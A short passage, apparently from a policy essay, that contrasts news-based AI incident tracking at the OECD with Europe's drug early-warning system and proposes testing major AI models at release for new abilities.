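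The OECD collects its incidents mainly from news stories, and the Commission acknowledges that the summaries are often too short to classify. A count of these incidents would therefore favour harms that journalists can easily see, such as fake nudes, over harms such as an employer's private search for a whistleblower.

European drug authorities rely less on victims coming forward. Since 1997, national laboratories have reported new substances to a shared warning system, often after finding them in samples seized by police or customs, so officials may learn about a drug before it has hurt many people. An AI regulator could similarly test each major model at release for abilities that earlier models lacked, and publish the results.
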